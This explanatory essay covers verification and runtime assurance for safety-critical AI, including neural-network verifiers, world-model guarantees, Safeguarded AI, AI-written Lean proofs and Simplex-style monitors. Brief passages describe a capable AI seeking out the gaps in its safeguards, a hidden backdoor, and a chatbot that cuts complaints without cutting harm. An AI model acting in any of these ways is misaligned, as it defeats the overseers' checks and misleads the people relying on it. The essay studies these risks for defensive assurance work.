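An authority would want better grounds for trusting a verifier than a clean record in a competition. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on the proposed input and looking at the output. For proofs, a verifier could supply a *proof certificate*, a mathematical object that a small program can check and whose validity implies that the property holds. In the two-neuron network, the certificate for *y* ≤ 1 could consist of the two inequalities from the linear relaxation. The checker would confirm that each one is valid and add them up. Because this check would not depend on how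 the verifier found the inequalities, a bug in the search could not produce a false proof that passed. The competition does not yet require such certificates, but Ladner and colleagues call them a longer-term goal.

### Randomised smoothing

When a network is too large to prove properties about, engineers can accept a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Randomised smoothing* provides such a guarantee by changing how the system uses the network. Suppose the braking network only chooses between "brake" and "do not brake". For each camera image, the system makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, runs the network on each copy and takes the majority decision.

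Let *p* be the probability that the network answers "brake" to a noisy copy. If someone alters the original image slightly, most of the noisy copies it could produce are still ones that the old image could have produced, so *p* cannot change much. Let *r* be the size of the alteration, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. In the worst case, *p* falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ),

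where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This stays above one half, and the majority answer therefore stays "brake", as long as *r* is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

For example, suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and the network answers "brake" to all of 1,000 noisy copies. By the 3/*n* bound, *p* is at least 0.997 with 95 per cent confidence, so no alteration up to about 0.69 can change the answer. In an image of 100 by 100 pixels, that allows a change of about 0.007 to every pixel, less than two of the 256 shades, or a change of 0.69 to a single pixel. If the network answered "brake" to all of a million copies, the limit would rise only to about 1.13.

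The method works for a network of any size, because engineers only have to run the network. However, the car would need a thousand runs for every image, and the network has to stay accurate on noisy images. The guarantee also covers only the majority vote, not the original network. Two verifiers in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, can fall back on a different probabilistic method, conformal prediction, when a network is too large for their exact methods.

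### What theory rules out

Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, limits what anyone can prove about programs in general. It states that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has that property.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever release the brakes, because it could then be used to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. For any program *P*, we can write a new program that runs *P* and then releases the brakes. The new program releases the brakes exactly when *P* stops, so checking it would show whether *P* stops.

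The theorem does not apply to the braking network, because it performs the same number of steps for every image. A verifier could in principle try both cases for every ReLU neuron and solve each resulting set of linear inequalities. That procedure always ends, so the remaining question is how long it takes.

Katz and colleagues state that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed solution to such a problem (here, a counterexample) is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Verification is this hard because ReLU networks can represent logic puzzles. Let *a*, *b* and *c* each be 0 for false or 1 for true. The neuron ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) then gives 1 if the statement "*a* or *b* or not *c*" is false, and 0 otherwise. A network can add up such neurons for a long list of statements,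 and other neurons can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. The total can be 0 exactly when all the statements can be true together, and deciding whether they can is a well-known NP-complete problem.

One of the competition's test sets consists of these networks. It has 100 puzzles, each with up to 100 variables, so the largest have about 10³⁰ possible assignments. Four tools still solved every puzzle.

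Such results are consistent with the theory. NP-completeness implies that, if P ≠ NP as is commonly believed, every method will be slow on some networks, but others may still be easy to verify. Engineers who want approval need a proof for only one network, and they can choose its size, design and training to make that proof easier. If their verifier returns "unknown", they can train a different network. They can get around Rice's theorem in a similar way, by writing their program in a restricted form that they know how to analyse.

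### The Alignment Trap

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) draws far stronger conclusions, including that no system can be both AI and safety-critical in the traditional engineering sense. Two of the preprint's five arguments concern networks like these.

The first is that checking whether a system is perfectly safe is *coNP-complete*. This is the counterpart of the result above, with the question changed from whether a counterexample exists to whether none does. The preprint extends the claim to systems that are allowed some errors, but only if the permitted error rate is below the smallest possible non-zero rate, which in effect still requires the system to make no errors.

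Although some networks are hard to verify, a given network may be easy. Yao anticipates this reply and argues that the worst case is the right one to study for advanced AI, because a capable system with the wrong goals would seek out the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. This argument confuses the worst input to a particular network with the worst network that anyone could give to a verifier. The hardness result concerns only the worst network. A proof about a particular network already covers its worst input, since it holds for every input in *X*. Yao also points out, correctly, that someone could hide a cryptographic backdoor in a system so that no verifier could find it. However, a sound verifier would then fail to prove the system safe, and an authority could refuse to approve it.

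The second argument is that robustly safe networks have *measure zero*, meaning that they take up no volume in the space of all possible weights, so a training procedure would almost never reach one. The proof sketch is that the boundary between safe and unsafe networks is thinner than the space around it, so the safe set has no interior. This does not follow, because a set can have a thin boundary without being thin itself, just as a disc has area even though its edge has none.

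The two-neuron network is a counterexample. Its output is never more than 1, and the specification allows 1.5. If each of its six weights changes by up to 0.1 in either direction, the output is still at most 1.21, so every network in that range is safe, and the range has a positive volume. In the preprint's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies (0.372 per cent) met the safety threshold. If safe policies had measure zero, a random sample would almost certainly contain none.

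Yao accepts that verification remains feasible if developers limit what a system can do, and ACAS Xu is such a system. Yao's pessimism fits current practice much better for the largest models, since a language model has many thousands of times more parameters than the transformers in the competition. The preprint's most persuasive point, which does not depend on the theorems, is that people use machine learning for tasks whose rules they cannot fully write down, and a verifier needs those rules.

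### Describing a pedestrian

ACAS Xu avoids this problem because its inputs are physical quantities. An engineer can define "directly ahead and close" by giving a range for the distance and for each angle. Nobody can define a pedestrian that way in the pixels that the braking network receives, so engineers usually prove the much weaker property that the network's output stays the same when a few known images change slightly.

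These changes can be very small. One competition test describes the view from a camera moving inside a room, as a robot's camera might. The tools settled up to 99 of its 100 problems, but the movements are only of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

Researchers have tried using a second network to describe realistic images. In one test set, a generator network draws the view from a car with another vehicle ahead, given the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. Another network uses the picture to estimate the distance. The verifier treats the two as one large network and tries to prove that the estimate stays close to the true distance whenever the five inputs stay within given ranges. The best tools settled 20 of 21 such problems, proving 8 and finding counterexamples to 12.

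This replaces thousands of pixels with five meaningful numbers, but the proof covers only images the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to produce a vehicle half hidden by spray, the proof leaves that case out. Engineers would have to show that the generator covers real roads, which they can do only by comparing its images with real ones, so the proof would depend on evidence from a sample, much like the test results it was supposed to improve on.

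### Rounding errors

Proofs about neural networks usually assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, so a neuron that adds 1 to this number and then subtracts 16,777,216 outputs 0 instead of 1. Rounding errors in real networks are usually far smaller, but they can add up over many layers. They also depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers.

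Rounding can make a verifier unsound. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic in Reluplex because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Their program regularly measured the accumulated error and restored its equations when the error became too large. They acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee soundness. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

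Even a correct proof that assumes exact real-number arithmetic may not hold for the network as it runs in the car. The competition had a similar problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the specification only to within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to meet the specification exactly and calculated all outputs with one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases may still come out differently on another system.

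Engineers can account for rounding errors in a proof by leaving a margin. If they know that rounding changes the output by at most *e*, they can prove *y* ≤ 1.5 − *e* instead of *y* ≤ 1.5. The two-neuron network has plenty of room for this margin, but would have none if the specification were *y* ≤ 1. The value of *e* depends on the chip and the software that runs the network, so a manufacturer that replaces either may have to calculate it again.

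## Guaranteed safe AI: a world model, a specification and a verifier

A proof about the braking network covers the braking pressures it outputs, but an authority wants to know whether the car stops. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding a model of the system's surroundings, called a world model, so that the specification can describe acceptable outcomes on the road instead of acceptable outputs from the network. The verifier then checks whether the system would meet that specification if the world behaved as the model describes. The paper calls a system with such a guarantee *guaranteed safe*, although the guarantee is always relative to the model.

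### How a proposed action passes through the three parts

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 70 metres away, and the learned controller proposes to hold that speed for one more second. The specification is that the car never reaches the obstacle. The world model contains the equations of motion, the half-second delay and the deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. The verifier calculates that the gap will be 50 metres after the extra second and the car will then need about 43 metres to stop, so it approves the proposal. If the obstacle were 60 metres away, the verifier would reject the proposal and the car would brake at once.

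The model can also allow for uncertainty. If the road may be wet, engineers can enter the deceleration as a range, such as 4 to 6. The verifier then has to use the worst value, at which the car needs 60 metres to stop, and it rejects the proposal at 70 metres too.

None of these steps depends on how the controller chose its proposal, so the controller can be a network that nobody understands. Engineers can also verify a whole *policy*, the rule by which a controller picks its actions, once before it is used. Checking single actions is easier because each check only has to cover a short period. But the car then has to complete each check in a fraction of a second, and it needs a safe alternative whenever a proposed action fails.

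This specification refers to the positions of the car and the obstacle, so nobody has to describe a pedestrian in pixels. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues recommend writing requirements for the whole system. But the world model still has to include how often the camera and its software report a gap of 70 metres when the true gap is 50, and engineers can only estimate that from test data.

### Grades of strength

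Under the formal definition, the specification should encode the level of risk that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and be conservative where possible. The guarantee may be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges to such a bound as the verifier uses more computing power. The third is much less useful to an authority, which may have to decide without knowing how far the estimate still is from the bound.

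Dalrymple and colleagues therefore grade the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Verdicts of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against models made by people | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
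| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties that are easy to formalise | Randomised tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic in which neural networks define some terms | Automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Written by AI in parts, all audited by people | Automated search that also uses internal states |
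| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive safety | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Such a search, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

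*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A formal proof doesn't need level 10, because a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof that no person could read.

The grades describe how much a method would achieve but give little indication of whether anyone can build it. The check on the braking car uses audited equations, a hand-written rule and a sound calculation, so it scores roughly 3, 3 and 9. A system can mix grades, with a strict model of its own brakes and a looser one of the people around it. However, a strong verifier cannot make up for a weak model, because a flawless proof about a level 1 simulator is only as trustworthy as the simulator.

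### A certificate that bounds the chance of a collision

When the world model includes chance, engineers can seldom prove that a collision is impossible, so they look for an upper bound on its probability. One certificate for such a bound is a *supermartingale*, a function *V* that assigns a non-negative number to every state in the world model. *V* is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and from any safe state its expected value one step later is no higher than its current value. Under these conditions, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of *V* in the starting state.

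Suppose a car has merged 10 metres behind a lorry and is dropping back. In the world model, the gap grows by 1 metre each second with probability 0.8 and shrinks by 1 metre with probability 0.2. A gap of zero is a collision. For a gap of *g* metres, try

*V*(*g*) = (1/4)^*g*.

This is never negative, and *V*(0) = 1. The expected value after one second is

0.8 × (1/4)^(*g* + 1) + 0.2 × (1/4)^(*g* − 1) = (0.2 + 0.8) × (1/4)^*g* = *V*(*g*),

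so *V* does not rise on average. The car starts with *g* = 10, and (1/4)¹⁰ is just under one in a million. The probability of a collision in this model, however long the car drives, is therefore below one in a million.

To see why, imagine a very large number of cars starting from the same gap, and freeze each car when it collides. The average of *V* over all the cars cannot rise above *V*(10), because *V* does not rise on average for the moving cars and does not change for the frozen ones. Since *V* is at least 1 for every frozen car and never negative for any car, the share of frozen cars cannot exceed *V*(10) at any time.

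The bound covers all future time only because the gap tends to keep growing. If the controller holds the gap at 10 metres, a run of bad luck will eventually close it. In that case, engineers can let *V* rise by up to *c* per step on average, and the probability of a collision within *T* steps is at most *V*(start) + *cT*. Suppose a 10-metre gap stays the same with probability 0.8 and shrinks with probability 0.2. Then *c* is about 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, and the bound for an hour of driving is about 0.2 per cent, roughly two thousand times the earlier bound.

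Nobody could guess a suitable *V* for a car with dozens of interacting variables, but a network can be trained to serve as *V*. Such a network is called a *neural certificate*. Training adjusts its weights until the conditions seem to hold, and a verifier then searches for a state where they fail. Any such state is added to the training data for the next attempt. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a plan for a British research programme, Nora Ammann expects this approach to help where an ordinary proof is out of reach, because checking a certificate is far easier than finding one. The verifier must still prove properties of a network, which limits how large the network can be. Failing to find a valid *V* does not show that the system is unsafe.

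### When the model is wrong

The certificate is a correct proof about a car whose gap grows with probability 0.8, but nothing in it would reveal that this probability was wrong. If the true probability is 0.6, the chance of a collision is about 1.7 per cent rather than one in a million. If it is 0.5, a collision is certain eventually.

An assessor can combine the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the model gives a bound of 10⁻⁶ and there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong. If nothing is known about what happens in that case, the total probability of failure could be as high as

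0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01.

The total is about 1 per cent, which is ten thousand times the proved bound. Improving the proof to 10⁻⁹ would barely change it. A wrong model does not always lead to a crash, but even if it did so only once in a thousand cases, it would add 10⁻⁵, ten times the proved bound.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula for errors that can arise at any step. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step, a system proved safe for *n* steps will stay safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one-second steps and an ε of one in a million, the risk of the system becoming unsafe within an hour is at most 0.36 per cent. Under the 3/*n* bound, supporting that ε takes about three million independent checks of the model without an error. Engineers therefore have to test the model instead of the controller, which still helps when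 the model consists of a few quantities they can measure well, such as the deceleration of a braking car.

### Biology, people and harm

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that the world model will never be good enough for the most serious threats. Formal proofs are about symbols, so at best they give guarantees about an approximation of the physical world. For example, nobody has the model of the human body or the data about its state needed to show that a new molecule is harmless.

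*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives several replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. That is right, but in biology the guarantee could become too weak to use. Another is that an AI system powerful enough to endanger humanity would need to plan reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. I don't think this follows, because a system's internal model can be accurate without being readable, and causing harm may take a much less accurate model than ruling it out.

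Another reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems the best reply, because an authority can dispute a written assumption about braking on wet roads more easily than one implicit in training data. But it does not answer Dickson's objection, because writing down an assumption about the human body does not make it accurate.

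People are also hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and easy to understand. They suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the specification to hold in every case. This avoids having to predict what people will do, but it can make a system useless. Suppose pedestrians stand 2 metres from the car's path and could run into the path at 3 metres per second. To be certain of stopping before a pedestrian just ahead reached its path, the car would have to pass at about 1 metre per second, slower than walking pace. For the car to go faster, engineers have to assume that pedestrians rarely run out, and they need evidence for that assumption.

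The specification can also be hard to write. "The car never touches a pedestrian" is easy to formalise once the model contains pedestrians. "The chatbot never gives harmful advice" is harder, because whether advice causes harm depends on who follows it and how, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Engineers could substitute something measurable, such as the number of complaints, but a capable system might reduce complaints without reducing harm. They could also try to learn the specification from people's choices, but the same choices often fit several goals, just as the delivery van might be minimising either time or energy.

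Dalrymple and colleagues respond that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what a system should do, and that AI could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two specifications differ. They also point to narrower tasks, such as building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. This needs only a list of forbidden sequences and a proof about the machine that compares orders with the list. The synthesiser would not recognise a dangerous sequence missing from the list, and its designers would again need Dickson's model of the body to make it do so.

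### Proof-carrying machines and Scientist AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who both contributed to the 2024 paper, had proposed a stricter scheme in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). It builds on *proof-carrying code*, which comes with a proof that it obeys stated rules. The computer checks the proof before running the code, so neither has to come from a trusted source. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend this to sensors, memory and processors, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and reveals tampering. The guarantees for larger machines would then follow from those of their parts.

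The hardware matters because attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties that the proofs left out. Formally verified chips could also enforce rules on AI developers, for example by working only in a permitted place or for a limited time. Dickson objects that a customer cannot check a proof about a physical machine as easily as a proof about a program, since someone has to keep inspecting the machine. Ammann acknowledges part of this problem, noting that outsiders need good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in front of them.

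For the learned components, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest extracting what a network has learned and rewriting it as ordinary code. Engineers could then trace requirements to code again, as conventional certification requires. But researchers have extracted such code only from small networks, and nobody knows whether a program that recognises pedestrians can be made short enough to verify.

Yoshua Bengio, another contributor, accepts a learned world model and tries to make it represent its uncertainty accurately. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed *Scientist AI*, which would have no goals of its own and take no actions. It would generate theories that explain the available data and answer questions by weighing their predictions. Developers could use it as a guardrail for another AI system. Before that system acted, Scientist AI would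 estimate the probability of harm, and the guardrail would block the action if the probability were too high.

The treatment example from Bellot and colleagues shows why considering several models is safer than relying on one. Two models fitted all the past data, but treatment 1 failed for 20 per cent of patients in one and 60 per cent in the other. An ordinary network might learn only the first and predict a failure rate of 20 per cent. A system that gave the two equal probability would predict 40 per cent, and a cautious guardrail could use the higher figure, 60 per cent.

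In principle, Bayesian statistics gives the right weight to every theory, but the exact calculation is usually impossible. Bengio's earlier work therefore trains a neural network to approximate the weights, with an error that should shrink as training continues. Dalrymple and colleagues place the resulting world model at level 2, or higher if it passes further checks. This approach could handle biology better than Tegmark and Omohundro's, since nobody has to write the model by hand. But an assessor has to trust that the network has trained for long enough, and that the theories it considers include the correct one or one close to it.

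### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's lead author, was its first director. His original plan centred on a *gatekeeper*, an AI system that would build world models and proofs and release another AI's output only with a guarantee. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, teams were to use it in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. Ammann writes that the programme's results were meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through such gatekeepers.

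One track would have given £18 million to a non-profit to develop the machine learning the gatekeeper needed. ARIA cancelled it in November 2025, shortly before applications for the main award closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the required skills anyway, and that the programme would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants.

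Ammann, now the director, set out the revised plan in May 2026. The £18 million funds open-source tools that help AI agents write models, specifications and proofs, and help people review them. She thinks international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely to arrive in time, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. In its current funding call, teams build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each result. The programme ends in late 2027.

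The programme changed direction partly because software produces results sooner than power grids do. The change also moves it to the field where world models are best. Engineers design a processor to follow a manual that defines each instruction, but no comparable manual exists for a patient or a street. Ammann still wants to reach energy, transport and medical devices later. For epidemiology, climate and similar sciences, she suggests that proofs may have to show that a model is consistent rather than correct, and in doing so she concedes much of Dickson's argument.

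### What verified software has achieved

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of a computer). In 2009, Klein and colleagues reported a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as its specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years and assumed that the hardware and a small amount of low-level code worked correctly.

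The US defence research agency DARPA then tested such software on real vehicles in a programme called HACMS. Ammann reports that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including attacks on a helicopter. In one test, the attackers started with access to part of the helicopter's computer system but could not take control of its essential functions.

These results matter for learned systems even though seL4 contains no machine learning. A verified microkernel can run a neural network alongside a conventional braking program and guarantee that a fault in the network never corrupts the program's memory, but it can't guarantee that the network recognises a child. Verifying seL4's 8,700 lines also took 20 person-years, or fewer than two lines per person per working day, which is too slow for most products.

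### Proofs written by AI

AI systems can now do much of this work, and their errors matter less here than elsewhere because an independent program checks the result. The usual tool is Lean, a language for writing theorems and proofs. Its *kernel*, a small program built on a few logical rules, accepts a proof only if every step follows. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

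*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) applies this division of labour to encryption programs. AI agents write the proofs and the intermediate steps, while people review the specifications against published standards. Lean checks every proof, so an assessor does not have to trust the agents. Slides by Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, describe an AI-assisted proof about part of a programming language's safety checks. The proof took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI.

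Google DeepMind published a much larger example in November 2026. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) verified security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the encryption protocol behind the messaging app Signal. These properties include *forward secrecy* and *post-compromise security*. Forward secrecy means that someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. Post-compromise security means that a conversation can become private again after a theft, provided the thief loses access.

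The work has the same three parts as the braking check. Its world model describes what each instruction of a common type of processor does and what an attacker can do. An AI agent drafted the specification, which describes the security properties, under human guidance. Other agents then wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which the verifier, Lean's kernel, checked. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that about 1.2 million of those lines concern the protocol's mathematics and 5.3 million connect it to machine instructions. The proof therefore covers the program that the processor runs, including any errors the compiler introduced when translating the programmers' code into instructions.

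The researchers also put two previously fixed bugs back into the code. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the system proved both altered versions insecure. This is a useful check on the specification, because a badly written one might have let the faulty versions pass.

According to DeepMind's announcement, the verification took four weeks. That time cannot be compared fairly with seL4's, because the company has not disclosed the cost and, as UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* notes, earlier verification work at Signal made the task faster. The result relies on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust, and on assumptions about the basic encryption operations, which the proof does not cover. Nor does it cover the whole app, so code added elsewhere could still copy a user's messages.

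An assessor must judge 26,000 lines instead of 6.5 million, a roughly 250-fold reduction that leaves few enough for people to read. But those lines are the hardest part to judge. The researchers spent most of their effort on specifications and concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove".

Chaudhuri sees "a long distance to go" before the method covers all software, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*. The team hopes to extend it to medical devices and power grids. Such a proof could show that an insulin pump's software always commands the dose its formula prescribes. Proving that the dose is safe for a particular patient would still require a model of the patient's body.

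## Runtime assurance: a simple verified controller that can overrule a learned one

*Runtime assurance* pairs a learned controller, such as the braking network, with a simple backup program. A monitor watches the learned controller and switches to the backup before the car breaks a safety limit. Engineers can prove that the backup will stop the car if it receives the distance to an obstacle in time, although nobody can prove that the network will recognise every child. This is a *certifiable architecture*, a system design whose safety claim depends on parts simple enough to prove or measure rather than on the learned part.

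### The Simplex design

The best-known version, Simplex, dates from the 1990s. Lui Sha set out its principle in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. According to Foo's summary in slides of the same title, reliability depends less on having many different components than on one simple, reliable core.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates this with two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot verify. The fast one runs first, under a small verified program that lets it reorder the list but not add, delete or change items. The small program then checks that the list is in order, which takes much less work than sorting it. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow one sorts the list, so the output is always correct even if the fast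 program has bugs.

A braking command is harder to check because there may be no single correct answer. Sha's solution is to check where the command would lead and allow any command, even a poor one, as long as the backup controller could still recover afterwards.

In the car, the braking network is the untrusted controller and the hand-written stopping rule is the backup. Ten times a second, the monitor checks the acceleration the network proposes. It works out whether the backup could still stop the car in time after the car had followed that command for a tenth of a second, much like the verifier's check in guaranteed safe AI. If it could, a switch passes the network's command to the engine and brakes. Otherwise the switch connects the backup.

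At 20 metres per second, the backup controller needs 43.3 metres to stop the car, and the car covers 2 metres between checks. The monitor can therefore accept a proposal to hold that speed only while the gap is at least 45.3 metres. A monitor that does not examine the proposal must allow for the worst one, so if the car can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, it must switch to the backup at about 46.1 metres.

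*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if it is within the system's safety limits and the backup, starting there, would keep the system in recoverable states from then on. A car 10 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second is no longer recoverable, even though it has not hit anything. In the Simplex design, the monitor accepts only commands that lead to a recoverable state, and the backup keeps the system in recoverable states. A car that starts in a recoverable state therefore never hits the obstacle, whatever the network outputs. Engineers could retrain the network, or replace it with any other controller, without redoing the proof.

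The difficult part is finding the recoverable states. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to find them. Engineers can calculate the full set in advance, for example with a certificate over a world model, but this becomes impractical for systems with many variables. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup from the current state at every step, although small errors in the simulation matter more the further ahead it looks.

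With simulation, even the backup can be an unverified program. The monitor accepts a new command only if the backup can supply a complete escape plan from the resulting state that passes a check. If the backup later fails to find a new plan, the system follows the last one that passed. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that this is safe. In one of its case studies, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the design prevented every collision. The proof depends on the monitor and its model of the aircraft, not on either controller.

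### What an authority would have to certify

An authority that accepts this argument can concentrate on the monitor, the switch and the backup. Sha says their designers must verify that faults in the untrusted part cannot corrupt the trusted parts, that the trusted parts run on time, and that the backup works despite the faults its designers planned for. A verified microkernel such as seL4 can help with the first requirement. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that puts the monitor and the backup on a separate chip.

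Aviation had designs like this before machine learning. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the Boeing 747's, which by 2008 had been in use for more than 25 years. According to Sha, the sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the simpler one can handle.

The aviation standard for this approach is ASTM International's F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which was first published in 2017 and written mainly for uncrewed aircraft. It requires designers to set two limits. The outer one marks the edge of safe operation, and crossing it means the design has failed. Crossing the inner one triggers the backup. Designers must account for every delay between the two limits, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

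F3269 also requires designers to work out the conditions that the design covers. These are the conditions in which some monitor reliably detects trouble and some backup can recover. Suppose the car's monitor works only in daylight and its backup only on dry roads. The design then covers only dry roads in daylight, and the maker may use the network only in those conditions, even if it also drives well in the rain at night.

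A system that follows F3269 still needs an authority's acceptance to be certified. Designers also can't ignore the quality of the learned part, since ASTM advises against using runtime assurance to make up for a poor design.

Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, examine how much an authority could relax its demands on the learned part. Aviation grades the rigour of software development from level A, for the most critical functions, down to level E. If the monitor and the backup meet level A, current practice allows the complex part to meet only level C. But the monitor must then detect every failure condition of the learned part under all operating conditions, and none of those failures may disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues think that isolating the monitor from the learned part could keep it from being disabled. They find it unclear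 whether a learned function can reach level C or whether any monitor can detect all its failures.

*Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems*, a 2020 slide deck from Collins Aerospace, argued that a learned component may still contain surprises, but that the architecture ensures they do not affect safety. That holds only for surprises the monitor can detect.

### Removing unsafe actions in advance

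During reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, some of which may be dangerous. Developers can penalize dangerous actions in the reward, but the agent may still take them. *Shielding* removes dangerous actions from the agent's choices.

Suppose a simulated car moves along a row of cells towards an obstacle. At each step it can raise its speed by one cell per step, hold it or lower it by one, and it then moves as many cells as its new speed. If it brakes as hard as it can from a speed of 3, it moves 2 cells, then 1, then none, so it needs 3 free cells to stop. From a speed of 2, it needs 1.

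Suppose the car has a speed of 2 and 5 free cells ahead. If it speeds up, it moves 3 cells and has only 2 left, one fewer than it needs to stop, so the shield removes that action. Holding its speed leaves 3 free cells, and slowing down leaves 4. Both are safe, so the agent may choose either.

For larger problems, a program can find the unsafe states by working backwards. It first marks all collisions. It then marks every state in which each available action can lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The shield then removes every action that could lead to a marked state. This method requires a model of the environment with a manageable number of states, and ten variables with 100 possible values each already give 10²⁰ states.

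Hobbs and colleagues write that researchers are still studying how best to use such a filter during training. An agent that has always trained behind a shield may never learn to avoid the actions the shield removes, so its developers cannot safely take the shield away afterwards.

### Changing a command as little as possible

A switch to full braking is abrupt. The system can also *chatter*, switching rapidly back and forth, if the network regains control as soon as the danger has passed and immediately causes it again. Designers can prevent chatter by leaving the backup in charge until the system meets a separate release condition. Or they can avoid the switch by using a *control barrier function* to adjust the network's commands.

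This is a function *h* of the system's state *x* that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. Suppose that the state changes at a rate of *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the command. The command must satisfy

∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) + α(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0.

The first term is the rate at which *h* changes under the command. The function α increases with *h* and is zero when *h* is zero. The inequality therefore lets *h* fall quickly when the system is far from the edge and more slowly as it gets closer, but never below zero. A filter checks the network's proposed command and, if it breaks the inequality, replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies it.

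For the car, assume that the brakes act at once and let *h* be the gap minus the stopping distance, *v*²/12. If α(*h*) is simply *h*, with time measured in seconds, the inequality becomes

*u* ≤ 6*h*/*v* − 6.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the network outputs zero acceleration, which would hold that speed. With a gap of 60 metres, the inequality allows any acceleration up to 2 metres per second squared, so the filter changes nothing. At 50 metres, the filter makes the car brake at 1 metre per second squared, and at 40 metres it increases the braking to 4. A Simplex switch would let the car hold its speed until the gap was just over 33 metres and then brake at 6. The filter brakes more gently but starts to intervene 20 metres earlier.

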